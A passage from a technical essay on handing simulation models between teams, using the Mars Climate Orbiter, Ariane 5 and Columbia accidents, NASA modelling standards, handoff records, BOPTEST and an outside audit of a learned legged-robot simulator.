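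The navigators might still have found the error if they had known the spacecraft better. A different navigation team had worked on the project during development. The team that flew the mission joined shortly before launch, attended neither of the two main design reviews and did not help test the ground software. Its members apparently assumed that the orbiter closely resembled an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor. But the orbiter's solar panels, unlike Global Surveyor's, were not symmetrical, so sunlight twisted the craft steadily in one direction and it had to fire its thrusters 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to cancel the effect by flipping the craft over once a day, but they later dropped the plan as unnecessary and did not tell the navigators.

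The navigators also did not know until long after launch that the spacecraft was sending Earth its own, correct figures for the firings. Comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the mistake. When the navigators found conflicts in their data, they tried to resolve them by e-mail instead of using the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies, which would have required somebody to follow up.

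A final course correction in mid-September was meant to bring the orbiter to within 226 kilometres of Mars. In the following days the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The craft could survive down to about 80. It came in at 57 kilometres, and NASA lost contact with it on September 23. Four days later, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about how the thruster firings had been modelled, and the error in the units was found two days later.

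### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on June 4, 1996, less than 40 seconds after its main engine ignited. Two guidance units, one active and one in reserve, measured its orientation and movement, and the main computer used their data to steer. The units' software was almost the same as on the older Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single calculation in that software.

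The calculation belonged to a function that aligns the guidance unit before launch. One result, the horizontal bias, depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The software converted this result to a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. On an Ariane 4, the value stayed safely below that limit. An Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value exceeded it. The unit treated this as a fault and shut itself down, as its specification required. The reserve unit, running identical software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that did not exist, and the rocket broke apart.

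The alignment function served no purpose after lift-off, but it ran for the first 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement more than ten years old. On the earlier rockets, keeping the function running allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds. A full realignment would have taken at least 45 minutes. Launch crews used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the rocket's software would match its predecessor's.

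The engineers analysed every operation that might fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This reasoning was wrong for the horizontal bias on Ariane 5. Several project partners, at different levels of the contract, had agreed to the decision. The source code contained no direct reference to the justification, and the board found that the volume of documents had "essentially obscured" it from outside reviewers, though not on purpose.

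The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's requirements. The supplier therefore built and tested the unit without it, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three unprotected variables. The unit's specification also listed no restrictions on its use. The board wrote that such a list should be mandatory for every critical device and would have revealed the conflict with the new flight path.

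Simulations of the complete flight could also have revealed the problem. The project originally planned to connect real guidance units to the simulation and feed them artificial signals, but in 1992 it decided to replace the units with software models. The board accepted the reasons as technically valid, such as that the artificial signals would not have been precise enough and that only a model could imitate equipment failures. But another reason was that the units had already passed their own tests, which had left out the flight path of Ariane 5.

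Engineers then ran many simulated flights using supplied models in place of the guidance units, and these models did not reproduce the overflow. After the accident, investigators ran the real unit's software with data from the flight, and it failed in the same way.

### Five ways to lose an assumption

The three accidents suggest five ways an assumption can go wrong at a handoff. The people who make it may never state it, or may state it where the recipients don't see it. The recipients may see it, but nobody checks whether it holds. People may remember a short label, such as "conservative", but forget the conditions under which it is true. Or the assumption may have been correct at first and become outdated.

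| What happened to the assumption | Columbia | Mars Climate Orbiter | Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stated | No clear example | No clear example | The guidance unit's specification gave no limit on horizontal velocity |
| Stated but not passed on | Managers never received a full account of the uncertainty in the analysis | Engineers dropped the daily flip and did not tell the navigators | Documents justified the three unprotected variables, but outside reviewers effectively could not see the reasoning |
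| Passed on but not checked | No clear example: the analyst had doubts about the model's use and ran it anyway | The specification required newton-seconds, and nobody confirmed that the file used them | The simulation team accepted that the units had passed their tests, which omitted the new flight path |
| Kept as a label without its conditions | "Conservative", which tests had shown only for small debris | "Heritage" from Mars Global Surveyor, which had different solar panels | "Qualified", which applied to tests without the new flight path |
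| True once, then outdated | "Large debris cannot hit the shuttle" | No clear example | "The value stays below the limit", which was true of Ariane 4 |

Assigning an event to a row sometimes takes judgment. The belief about large debris, for instance, was probably never true. It was certainly out of date by 2003, because two flights before Columbia's last, about 240 cubic inches of foam had come off the same part of the tank in one piece and dented the cover of an electronics box on one of the boosters. Ariane's conversion limit appears under several headings because it became outdated, its justification was hard to find and nobody tested it against the new flight path.

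The classification is useful mainly because the remedies differ. The Mars orbiter's specification already stated the units correctly, so the project needed a test rather than more documentation. For Ariane 5, one sentence of documentation giving the largest horizontal velocity that the unit could tolerate might have been enough, if somebody had compared it with the planned flight.

A label such as "conservative" needs its conditions stated each time someone uses it. "Conservative for foam and ice up to 3 cubic inches, on single tiles" is clumsy, but anyone using it to dismiss a prediction about 1,200 cubic inches would have noticed the difference. Under NASA's modelling standard, which followed from the Columbia inquiry, such limits should be put in writing. Missing conditions are easy to overlook because people who repeat the label are repeating part of a true finding.

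To catch outdated assumptions, teams need to review them whenever the real system or the use of the model changes. Otherwise a part can remain long after the reason for it has gone, like the alignment function on Ariane 5 or the old climate modules in some economic models. The review has to include parts that have never caused trouble. The Ariane project seems to have kept the function partly because changing working software looked riskier than leaving it alone, which is usually a sensible view.

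Some of what went wrong does not fit the classification, because the information should have gone from the model's users to its builders. The Crater analyst had reservations and the Mars navigators had noticed discrepancies for months, but neither got this evidence of a problem to someone who could interpret it. Similarly, an optimizing team that sees its policy do something strange may have the first sign of an error that the modelling team could explain in minutes, but no established way to ask about it.

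### Accidents as evidence

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often assumptions get lost between teams. Boards investigate projects that failed, and there are no comparable reports on projects that made the same mistakes without failing. The Ariane 5 board remarked that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with "literally thousands" of problems and potential failures. If nine out of ten failed projects had badly documented assumptions, that would mean little unless the figure for successful projects were lower, and nobody has counted. The reports also cannot show that moving work between offices, as Boeing did, is more dangerous than leaving it where it is.

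Hindsight makes the decisive fact look more obvious than it was. Before the flight of Ariane 5, the horizontal bias was one of three unprotected variables, each with a plausible justification. On Mars Climate Orbiter, formatting errors had kept the navigators from using the file for four months, and the board found that this delay made it harder for them to detect and investigate the real fault quickly. The causes a board lists also depend on its task. The Mars Climate Orbiter board wrote its first report in a few weeks to protect Mars Polar Lander, which was about to arrive, and it concentrated on causes that might also affect that mission.

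The reports give stronger evidence for how each loss occurred than for organizational causes such as poor communication or training. Investigators reproduced the Ariane failure from the code and the flight data, and the Mars board could compare the file with its specification. The organizational causes are probably real, but an investigator who looked for them in a successful project would likely find them there too.

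These lessons are also limited as a guide to training in a model, because none of the three cases involved an optimizer. People were using a model, a file or a program for analysis or reuse, and circumstances took it outside its limits. Crater's input was determined by a loose piece of foam, whereas a search would have selected the input, tending towards values for which the model's error was favourable.

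The same assumptions could be lost in a training project. If a team trained a controller in a simulator whose thrusters were 4.45 times too weak, the controller would learn to fire them for about 4.45 times too long. It would be learning a wrong number accurately rather than exploiting the simulator, and the first real test would probably reveal the error. The Ariane error could be worse. If a team searched for the most efficient flight path in a simulation with idealized guidance units, the simulation would not penalize paths that exceeded the real units' limit. If faster paths scored better, the search would move toward that limit and past it. These examples are hypothetical, but they suggest that a lost assumption is at least as dangerous when the model's user is an optimizer.

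### Who knows a model's faults

Accident reports may contain little about ordinary projects, but studies of people working with models can fill part of the gap. They address questions such as whose confidence in a model should be taken seriously.

MacKenzie (1998) argued in *The Certainty Trough* that confidence in a technology does not simply rise with knowledge of it. The name refers to a curve that plots people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from where it is made. Those who make it are fairly uncertain because they have seen the compromises and awkward results. Uncertainty is lowest among people who use it and are committed to it but had no part in making it, and it rises again among outsiders and opponents. MacKenzie presented the curve as a schematic pattern suggested by several studies, not as a measurement.

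An optimizing team would normally be at the bottom of the trough. It depends on the supplied model but sees only the finished product, not the choices its builders made between unsatisfactory equations. If the pattern holds, the team's confidence is weak evidence of the model's quality. Some modellers describe a similar experience. "The more you know about models, the less you trust them," the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe said in the Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*, adding that one also tests them harder.

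The accidents fit this pattern only in part. After the foam strike on Columbia, the engineers working on the problem were more worried than the managers who would receive their results, as the trough would predict. But the Crater analyst also had doubts, despite being relatively new to the model. On Ariane 5, some of the people who were wrongly confident about the horizontal bias were on the teams that designed the system.

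Myanna Lahsen published a study of climate modelling in 2005, based on interviews and on time spent among climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they work with. She found that the modellers were sometimes less able than some of their users to identify a model's shortcomings. A plausible explanation is that users who work with observations of real clouds or storms every day notice when simulated ones look wrong, whereas modellers spend their days with the code. The study was qualitative and covered one field, so it cannot show how common this is, but it does show that asking a model's builders about its shortcomings is not always enough.

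Lahsen also found it difficult to separate the developers of climate models from the users, because people at many sites contribute to a single model, and each group builds one part and uses the rest. In Brenna's *Cultures of simulations vs. cultures of calculations revisited*, a climate-model user writes that it is basically impossible for one person or a small group to know a modern climate model in detail, and that even the developers of its main parts have limited knowledge of the others. Users generally know even less about the code.

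A model's makers may also be unable to work out where an error comes from. *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin, 2023) cites a claim by the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg that climate scientists cannot tell how much each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole. If they are right, a team may know that its model gets rainfall wrong in some region but not which assumption is responsible or what else that assumption affects.

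The same difficulty arises with smaller models that a team assembles from existing parts. Choi and colleagues, for example, built their plasma simulation from several models they had already been using. An optimizing team that received such a simulation could question the people who assembled it, but would need the developers of the parts to answer some of its questions. It would also help to find earlier users who had compared the results with measurements.

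### Conflicting assumptions in reused software

*Architectural Mismatch* (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom, 1995) is the best-known account of combining software parts from different makers. It describes an attempt to build a design tool called Aesop from four existing pieces: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, and two mechanisms by which programs exchange messages. The pieces were good choices by the usual standards, since each had been used in several earlier projects, ran on the team's machines and came with its source code. The team estimated that joining them would take six months and one person-year of work.

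The project took two years and nearly five person-years, and the result was huge and slow. Saving a diagram of about 20 objects at first took several minutes. The team traced almost all of its problems to conflicting assumptions, built into the pieces, about the system around them. Nearly all of these assumptions were implicit. One of the most serious was about which piece controlled the program's main sequence of events. The team had to rewrite a critical part of one piece to make it work with another.

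A team that connects a supplied simulator to a learning algorithm can run into the same conflict. The simulator's builders may have written it to run from beginning to end by itself, while the algorithm has to stop it after every step, change an input and sometimes return it to an earlier state. If the builders never planned for that return, an internal variable may keep its old value when the rest of the simulation resets, and the next rollout then starts from a condition that could not occur in reality.

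Garlan and colleagues sorted the assumptions into four groups. The first covers the components, including what they need from the system beneath them and which of them controls the order of events. The second covers the connections between components, such as the format of the data they exchange. The third covers the overall structure of the system, and the fourth covers the process of building it, such as the order in which developers must assemble the pieces. The Mars orbiter's units of measurement would belong in the second group. The assumption that a guidance unit would fly on an Ariane 4 is harder to place, because it concerns the physical world and not the surrounding software. A list of software assumptions therefore covers only part of what a modelling team would need to record.

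Aesop is a single project, described by the developers who underestimated it. They acknowledged that they might have been poor at building systems, but doubted it because they thought other developers would recognize the problems. The case is still instructive because they were reasonably skilled, could read all the code, and used each piece for its advertised purpose, so the usual excuses did not apply. Developers can evidently have the source code of a supplied model without knowing its assumptions.

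Unlike the errors in the three accidents, most of Aesop's mismatches were visible to the developers. Programs failed to work together or ran far too slowly, and somebody had to find out why. The Mars orbiter's file loaded normally once its format was correct, and Crater returned a depth even though the piece of foam was 400 times too large for it. A supplied model can run smoothly in the optimizing team's software, with every visible mismatch repaired, and still contain wrong assumptions about the physical system.

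In a follow-up with the same main title, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) reported that the problem had persisted, even though developers by then reused thousands of lines of other people's code for every line they wrote. Shared standards and common platforms prevented some mismatches. Building an early working prototype exposed others while they were still easy to fix, but did not reveal their causes. Developers could also use formal languages to state what a component requires and provides, but few did, and documentation remained "impoverished at best".

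## What to hand over with a model

The engineers who measured the cooling fan didn't know that another team would search speeds they had never tested. If they had known, they could have warned that team or measured a few more speeds. A handoff therefore goes best when the people who will use the model first describe what they plan to do with it. Both teams then judge whether the model suits that plan, and the modelling team writes down what the users need to know, in a form they are likely to notice.

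### Stating the proposed use

A useful description of a proposed use covers what the optimizer may vary, how far, and what it will try to maximize. For the fan, it could read: "We will vary the running speed from zero to maximum, look for the highest value of heat removal minus power use, and run the real fan at the speed we find." A phrase like "design of the cooling system" would not give the engineers enough detail to identify problems with the plan.

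For a policy, the description should also cover how often it acts, what it observes, roughly how many simulated steps the search will take, and whether the policy will keep learning on the real system. The list of things it can control needs particular care. In Lausanne, a list of every coil and its permitted role would have let the engineers object, before the experiment, to the controller's unexpected use of some coils.

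If the modelling team hasn't built the model yet, the proposed use also affects what should go into it. *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (Antonova and Cruciani, 2017) describes an early example, in which a robot had to turn a tool held between two fingers by swinging its arm and loosening or tightening its grip. The robot was a Baxter, whose design gives up some speed and precision for safety and lower cost, so it does not carry out commands instantly or exactly.

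Antonova and Cruciani trained policies in V-REP, a general-purpose simulator that they considered relatively high-fidelity. These policies failed completely on the real robot, which swayed the tool in random directions or dropped it. The researchers also wrote a much simpler simulator, with equations for a two-link arm moving in a plane and a basic friction model. They added random delays of up to 10% to the simulated arm and finger movements and 10% noise to the friction. A policy trained in this simulator succeeded on the real robot in about 93% of 30 trials, and in about 83% of 30 trials with a second tool whose friction they had not estimated.

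Antonova and Cruciani blame the failure of the V-REP policies on the simulator's oversimplified treatment of control. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because the two simulators differed in other ways too, and they don't report how many trials the V-REP policies had. They also built the simple simulator themselves, so the study did not test a handoff between teams. But it shows why a modelling team should ask what a learning algorithm will do with its model. A physicist studying the arm's motion might reasonably leave out command delays, but those delays can ruin a policy that has to time its grip. The same gap between an action and its effect exists outside robotics. Antonova and Cruciani point out that giving a patient a medicine does not guarantee that the patient takes it.

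### Judging whether the model suits the use

NASA's modelling standard has separate terms for the uses a model's builders intended, the uses they allow, the uses its users want, and the uses they eventually put it to. The fan example shows how these can differ.

| Term | Meaning | The cooling fan |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The purpose the builders expect the model to serve | Predicting heat removal at ordinary running speeds |
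| Permissible use | The purposes the builders formally allow after testing the model | Predicting and comparing speeds from 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Proposed use | The specific application somebody wants | Searching all speeds from 0 to 1 for the best score |
| Accepted use | A proposed use for which an assessment has found the model sufficient | Searching speeds from 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Actual use | What the users really do with the model | Searching all speeds from 0 to 1, since nobody made an assessment |

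Users decide whether to accept a proposed use by comparing it with the model's permissible uses. According to a handbook for the standard (NASA, 2026), they check whether the kind of use is permitted, whether the model's assumptions and omissions suit the application, whether the application's range of values falls within the model's limits, and whether the results are accurate enough. The handbook gives the example of a flow model that treats air as a perfect gas. This works for many flows below the speed of sound and slightly above it, but it may be wrong for a spacecraft entering an atmosphere, where the gas becomes so hot that it behaves differently.

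The comparison of ranges has to use the domain of validation, not the wider limits within which the model produces results. An optimizing team can easily confuse the two, because software tends to enforce the wider limits, and any value it accepts looks permitted. NASA also notes that each output can have its own domain of validation. The fan's power formula holds at any speed, but its heat formula is supported only between 0.4 and 0.8, so a score that combines the two is supported only in that range.

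If a proposed use goes beyond the model's permissible uses, NASA's handbook says users can either narrow it or knowingly proceed at risk. It also recommends running further tests at every opportunity to enlarge the domain of validation.

Under NASA's standard, users who do proceed outside the domain must attach a warning to the model and its results, stating which limit they exceeded, by how much, and with what likely consequences. When they report to decision makers, they must also disclose violated assumptions, unmet acceptance criteria, error messages and known defects, each with at least a rough estimate of its effect. The shuttle managers who decided that the foam strike on Columbia was harmless never received such an account.

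These warnings suit someone who runs a model a few times and presents the results. When a team uses the model to search for a policy, most of the runs outside the model's domain never appear in a report, but they still affect the policy. For example, a policy may have spent a tenth of its training in conditions that nobody validated, even if every rollout in the final presentation stays inside the domain. It would make sense for the optimizing team to report the fraction of training spent outside the domain and attach the warning to the policy itself.

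A model can comply with the standard and still be poor, because NASA requires teams to determine and report a validation grade but sets no minimum, leaving each project to decide what is acceptable. Grades run from 0 to 4. For a 4, the model's results must compare favourably with the real system in its operating environment, and the tests must span the system's whole domain of operation. A 2 requires only that the tests fall somewhere within that domain. The fan formula would probably get no more than a 2, since the measurements cover less than half of the possible speeds.

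A learned simulator may have no equations to inspect. NASA's handbook advises teams to evaluate AI models that predict a real system's behaviour much as they would other statistical models. They should ask where the training data came from, what choices went into building and training the model, and how well it performs on independent data. They should also check that the data include abnormal conditions and are not "too clean", since a model trained on tidy data may be unable to handle noisy inputs. The handbook warns that developers often keep the training data private even when they publish a model's weights, so a recipient cannot always check this.

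Teams often train a fast model, called a surrogate, to imitate a slower physics simulator. The surrogate inherits all of the simulator's assumptions and adds limitations of its own, so a team that receives only the surrogate needs the records for both. Agreement to within 1% between the surrogate and the simulator does not show how well the simulator matches the real world.

### Writing the record

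NASA requires modellers to record each assumption, the reason for it, and its consequences for the intended uses. The consequences are the hardest of these for an outsider to work out. For example, a machine-learning team that reads only "constant air density" is unlikely to know that it needs to be careful on hot days, when the model will overestimate cooling.

A record for the fan fits on one page. The fields below also suit larger models, although many entries would be much longer.

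| Field | What it covers | Entry for the cooling fan |
|---|---|---|
| Version and contact | Which model this is, and who answers questions about it | Version 1.0; name and telephone number of the engineer who made the measurements |
| Units | The unit and reference frame of every quantity | Heat and power in kilowatts; speed as a fraction of maximum |
| Time step and delays | How often the model updates, and how late actions take effect | None; the model gives steady values and omits the time the fan needs to change speed |
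| Action limits | What the real machine accepts | Speeds from 0 to 1 |
| Tested range | Where somebody has compared the model with reality | Speeds from 0.4 to 0.8 only; heat removal may not follow the formula outside this range |
| Calibration data | Which data the builders used to set the parameters | All the measurements; none kept back for a separate test |
| Known bad regions | Where the model is known to be wrong | None known, but nobody has looked outside the tested range |
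| Omitted events | What can happen in reality but not in the model | Blocked filters, worn bearings, power cuts |
| Resets and end conditions | What a restart restores, and why a run ends | None; each calculation stands alone |
| Simulator-only powers | What a user can do in the model but not in reality | Jump between speeds instantly and without wear |

The tested range in the record would have prevented the error. The optimizing team would have searched only from 0.4 to 0.8 and found the best speed, 0.8. Because that speed is at the edge of the tested range, the team would also have had a reason to ask what happens at higher speeds. At 0.9, the engineers would have measured 80 kW of heat removal, not the 90 kW the formula predicts. The record lists the action limits next to the tested range because the two are easily confused.

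For models that run over time, the entry on end conditions needs more thought. A simulated attempt may end because the real machine would shut down, because the equations have stopped working, or because the programmers wanted to save computing time. If the learning algorithm treats a time limit as a real ending, it may ignore later harm, and a policy could learn to overheat a motor in the last few seconds.

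Omitted events are hard to list because there are so many. It may help to ask the people who operate the real system what it has done that surprised them. They might mention problems like the Lausanne power supplies that sometimes got stuck.

If the field for delays is empty, the model may have no delay, or nobody may have thought about delays. For uncertainty, NASA accepts a number, a description in words, or a clear statement that neither is available, and the same rule would work for every field. The optimizing team would then know to test anything marked "not known."

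The contact person matters partly because users also need to send information back to the model's developers. NASA requires a record of each defect from discovery to closure, and recommends giving users a way to report unusual results to the developers. Its outline for a user's guide includes examples of results that agree poorly with real data as well as ones that agree well. The poor examples may be more useful, because someone who has seen how a model fails is more likely to recognize the failure in a policy's behaviour.

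### Powers that only a simulator has

A learning algorithm can do things in a simulator that it could never do in the world. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, discuss running parallel copies, returning to a chosen state, and drawing several outcomes from the same state and action. They also include the usual way of tuning an algorithm's settings, in which a team tries many settings and discards the bad runs. In the world, the team would bear the consequences of those runs.

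Their small experiments show that these powers can matter a lot. PQN, an algorithm designed to learn from many copies of an environment, learned a simple video game much more slowly with one copy than with 128. They also trained PPO, a common algorithm, on a standard exercise called Mountain Car, with and without occasional resets to random states. The version with resets learned a better policy, which stayed better after the resets stopped.

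Vandergrift and colleagues want researchers to declare whether they are trying to solve a simulator or using it as a stand-in for learning in the real world. They treat training a policy in a simulator and then transferring it as a separate case, where solving the simulator is a legitimate step. An optimizing team can therefore freely use capabilities that only a simulator offers during training, as DeepMind did when it used 5,000 copies of its tokamak simulator.

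Problems arise if the finished policy still depends on abilities that only the simulator provides. A controller that tries out several actions in the simulator before choosing one can't do this on a real machine unless a fast enough copy of the model runs beside it. A policy that is supposed to keep learning after deployment will have a single machine and no way to undo a mistake, so its learning speed with thousands of simulated copies is a poor guide to its speed on the real one. Access to internal variables that no real sensor measures is another such ability, and the agent in the Doom experiment used it.

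NASA's handbook lists parallel runs and restarts from an arbitrary point as features that a statement of intended use can mention. If the modelling team permits restarts, it should say which starting states are physically realistic. The software may let a user start with a warm room inside freezing walls, and a policy trained from such states would be learning from conditions that hardly ever occur in a real building.

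### Prose, metadata and automatic checks

Only prose can explain why the builders made an assumption and what that assumption would mean for a new use. But prose helps only if people find it and read it. On Ariane 5, outside reviewers missed an important justification because there was so much documentation.

Structured metadata is information about the model in a fixed format that a program can read. If both sides record their units this way, software can compare them and block a connection between pound-force seconds and newton-seconds. The software cannot verify that the entries are true. It would have accepted the Mars orbiter's data if the values, which were in pound-force seconds, had been labeled as newton-seconds.

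An automatic check can stop a run, or at least record a warning, when an input leaves the permitted range. This is especially useful in a search, because nobody consults the documentation between simulated steps. NASA's handbook recommends checks for any condition that may invalidate the results, such as a value beyond the end of a lookup table, but allows developers to make them optional when a program has to run fast. An optimizing team nearly always wants a fast simulator, so it may well receive or build a version without the checks, and it should ask whether they are included. If stopping the run is impractical, the program can count the steps outside the permitted range, which takes very little computation.

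The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is an open standard for exchanging simulation models between programs. A model in this format, called a functional mock-up unit (FMU), is a single archive that contains the model's code and a machine-readable description of its variables. The description gives each variable's name and role, such as input or output, and can include its unit, minimum, maximum and an explanation. The standard defines the commands that other programs use to set inputs, advance the simulation and read the results. It also provides a way to declare whether a model can save its state and return to it later.

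This removes much of the work of connecting one team's model to another team's software. But although the builders can put documents in the archive, FMI does not require them to say where they compared the model with reality, which events they left out, or how they chose the parameters. The fan formula could be a valid FMU with a minimum speed of 0 and a maximum of 1, and the optimizing team would still make the same mistake.

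Even carefully chosen minimums and maximums can mislead, because each applies to only one variable. Suppose the engineers had tested the fan at speeds up to 0.8 in cool air, but only up to 0.5 in hot air. A maximum speed of 0.8 and a maximum temperature of 35 °C would both be correct, but together they would allow a speed of 0.8 at 35 °C, which nobody had tested. A better check would test the combination of values, for instance by measuring how far a point lies from the nearest tested one.

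### An interface for testing building controls

BOPTEST, the Building Optimization Testing Framework, shows how much of a handoff record a software interface can supply. It provides simulated buildings on which developers can test controllers for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. *User Case Narratives*, from the International Building Performance Simulation Association (IBPSA), explains that a developer chooses a building and the software starts it in a container (a package holding a program and what it needs to run). The developer can then request documentation and a list of the available control and measurement signals, with their units, descriptions, minimums and maximums.

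Next, the developer sets the control step, the simulated time between decisions. According to IBPSA's *API Summary*, a separate command starts the simulation at a given time after a warm-up period and clears the earlier data and performance calculations. The command takes a start time and a warm-up length, not a list of temperatures, so users can't use it to set an arbitrary starting state. The controller then advances the simulation step by step and can request a performance summary at the end, including the energy cost.

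This exchange leaves out some assumptions. The simulated buildings already contain ordinary controllers. IBPSA's *Reference Test Case Development* describes two inputs for every replaceable signal, one for the new value and one that activates it. A policy that takes over only the heat pump therefore trains alongside the controllers the builders chose for everything else. A real building may have different controls, which could respond to the policy in ways it never encountered in training. The optimizing team could not foresee this from the unit and range of the heat pump's signal.

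The record for a model should also describe the errors in any forecasts supplied with it. *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2024) tested a controller on three simulated buildings, with BOPTEST supplying forecasts of weather, occupancy, and heat produced indoors. Few building operators know in advance when occupants will arrive, so a perfect forecast would give the controller another advantage that exists only in simulation.

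BOPTEST is also easy to copy. *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control Algorithms in Building Optimization Testing Framework (BOPTEST)* (2023) ran several copies of the simulated buildings at once to produce data for surrogates, used the surrogates to design controllers, and then tested the controllers in the same simulated buildings. This is a fair test of whether a controller can cope with the surrogate's errors, but it cannot reveal an error in BOPTEST's own physics, because both the data and the test came from BOPTEST.

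*SINERGYM* (2024), which compares software for this kind of research, reports that BOPTEST also has an interface in the Gymnasium format, a common way of connecting environments to reinforcement learning algorithms. A machine-learning team can therefore use its usual algorithm without knowing much about buildings. This is an advantage, but it also means the team can train a policy without reading the documentation.

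### One team or two

The Lausanne physicists could tell the machine-learning researchers where their simulator was unreliable, which is one reason to combine the two teams. NASA's handbook gives this some support. It warns that model developers usually work in separate organizations from the people who run the real system or the experiments, and that these organizations don't always communicate effectively. When time and money are short, they may validate a model with old measurements that they wrongly assume are suitable. The best remedy, according to the handbook, is complete and open communication.

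Yet the handbook also recommends that the people checking the model and the people checking the experimental data not exchange actual results before validation, and that the project decide in advance what counts as good agreement. Otherwise the results could influence what people are willing to accept. For a similar reason, NASA's standard gives independent reviews a higher grade than internal ones. For the top grade, the reviewers must also reproduce the validation results themselves.

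The handbook emphasizes the danger of accepting an invalid model, which it calls the "model user's risk". This can happen when the reference data are also wrong in a way that agrees with the model, so nobody has a reason to investigate. A close-knit team that calibrates and tests its model with the same faulty sensor could easily make this mistake.

An optimizing team has its own reason to be lenient, because a generous model makes its results look better. If it can request changes to the model, it will probably report errors that lower its score sooner than errors that raise it. This can happen without any dishonesty, because people tend to look for a bug when a result disappoints them.

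The two concerns are compatible because they apply to different information. The teams can share assumptions, known failures and plans from the start, and work side by side if they like. Somebody who gains nothing from a high score should hold back some of the test data and decide whether the model passes. In a small project, this person could be a colleague from another group.

Even a joint team needs a written record, because some of its members will leave. The Mars orbiter had one navigation team during development and another in flight.

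### Evidence that records help

The evidence for handoff records in modelling is mostly indirect. Before writing the first version of its handbook, NASA evaluated four of its own modelling projects, including models of a crew capsule landing in water and a spacecraft's powered descent to Mars. The evaluations supported a structured process, consistent terms and attention to a model's limits. NASA drew these lessons from projects in progress and didn't compare projects that kept records with projects that didn't. To support its worksheet for modellers, the handbook cites research from aviation and surgery, including a 2009 study that found fewer deaths and complications when surgical teams used checklists.

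Hospital shift changes are a closer analogue, because one person has to tell another what to watch for. I-PASS, a method for handing over patients, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) compared errors before and after I-PASS was introduced in nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada, covering 10,740 admissions.

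Per 100 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8, a 23% drop, and cases of preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3, a 30% drop. The rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from the later patients being healthier. Spoken handoffs still took roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

The decline in errors was statistically significant at six of the nine sites. The study had no control group, so other improvements during the same period may explain part of the decline. As part of I-PASS, the hospitals also trained doctors, had experienced colleagues observe their handoffs and give feedback, and ran a campaign to change habits, so the results don't isolate the effect of a written record.

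How far they apply to models is also uncertain. Doctors hand over patients every day and can learn from practice, while a simulator may change hands only once. Doctors also have similar training, whereas a plasma physicist and a machine-learning researcher may use the same word differently without noticing. These differences could make a structured handoff more valuable for models, or harder to do well. The 23% should not be used as an estimate for engineering projects.

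The synthesis step of I-PASS would be easy to copy. In that step, the person receiving the patient repeats the main points back to the person who is leaving. Before training starts, an optimizing team could explain to the modelling team where it thinks the model is reliable and what it is about to do. In the fan example, the optimizing team would have said that the formula covers every speed from 0 to 1, and the engineers could have corrected them immediately.

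## Testing a supplied model before training in it

A handoff record can contain only what the modelling team knew and thought to write down. The optimizing team can find some of what is missing by testing the model. The best time to test is before training starts, because people have less reason to look for faults once training has produced a high score.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) tested a simulator that other researchers had published, using their released files and a few answers from one of them. Singh then trained policies in many versions of the simulator to see whether the test results predicted how well the policies would walk. Of existing studies, this one probably comes closest to the situation of an outside team that inherits a learned simulator.

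### An outside audit of a robot simulator

The simulator, called the Robotic World Model, simulates ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints. It predicts the robot's state a fiftieth of a second ahead from the last 32 states and joint commands. Each state is 45 numbers that describe the body's motion and tilt and each joint's angle, speed and torque. The developers trained policies in rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds. They released their code, a trained copy of the simulator, a 200-second recording of walking and a walking policy.

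Singh first rebuilt the simulator from the papers and the code. The rebuild gave exactly the same outputs as the original, and the same losses and gradients (the numbers that steer training), so mistakes in the rebuild could not explain any later result. The comparison also meant reading the source code line by line, which turned up details missing from the papers. For example, the paper describes only two loss terms, while the code has seven, and the released settings switch off three of them.

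The audit had to test the policies outside the simulator they were trained in. Singh had no robot and instead built a separate physics model of ANYmal D in MuJoCo, the engine used in the hide-and-seek experiment. The developers' own policy walked well in this model, falling in only 1 of 80 episodes.

### Facts missing from the release

The recording's 10,000 rows contain ten 20-second walks joined end to end. It looks like one long walk because the column that should mark the end of each walk contains only zeros. Singh found the joins by noticing ten rows in which every joint speed and every command was exactly zero, as happens when a simulated robot is reset. The developers' training code cuts the recording into windows of 40 rows, and 352 of the 9,961 windows crossed a join, so they showed the robot jumping from one walk to the start of another. This did no measurable harm to the trained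 simulators, but it is still a fault because a window that crosses a join can carry test data into the training set.

The zeros also revealed a timing error in the evaluation code. A policy network would not output twelve exact zeros, so the zeros had to belong to the reset in the same row. Each row therefore pairs a state with the command that produced it. The training code used that pairing, but the evaluation code fed the simulator the previous row's command. This made the released simulator look worse than it was, raising the measured error by 55% one step ahead and by 37% at 32 steps, with no clear effect from 100 steps on.

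The robot does not fall in any of the 10,000 rows. It trots on flat ground throughout, following about twenty velocity commands. The simulator can detect falls only through a second network, which predicts when a fall ends an episode. The developers trained this network only on recorded states, but during a rollout its inputs are the main network's predictions.

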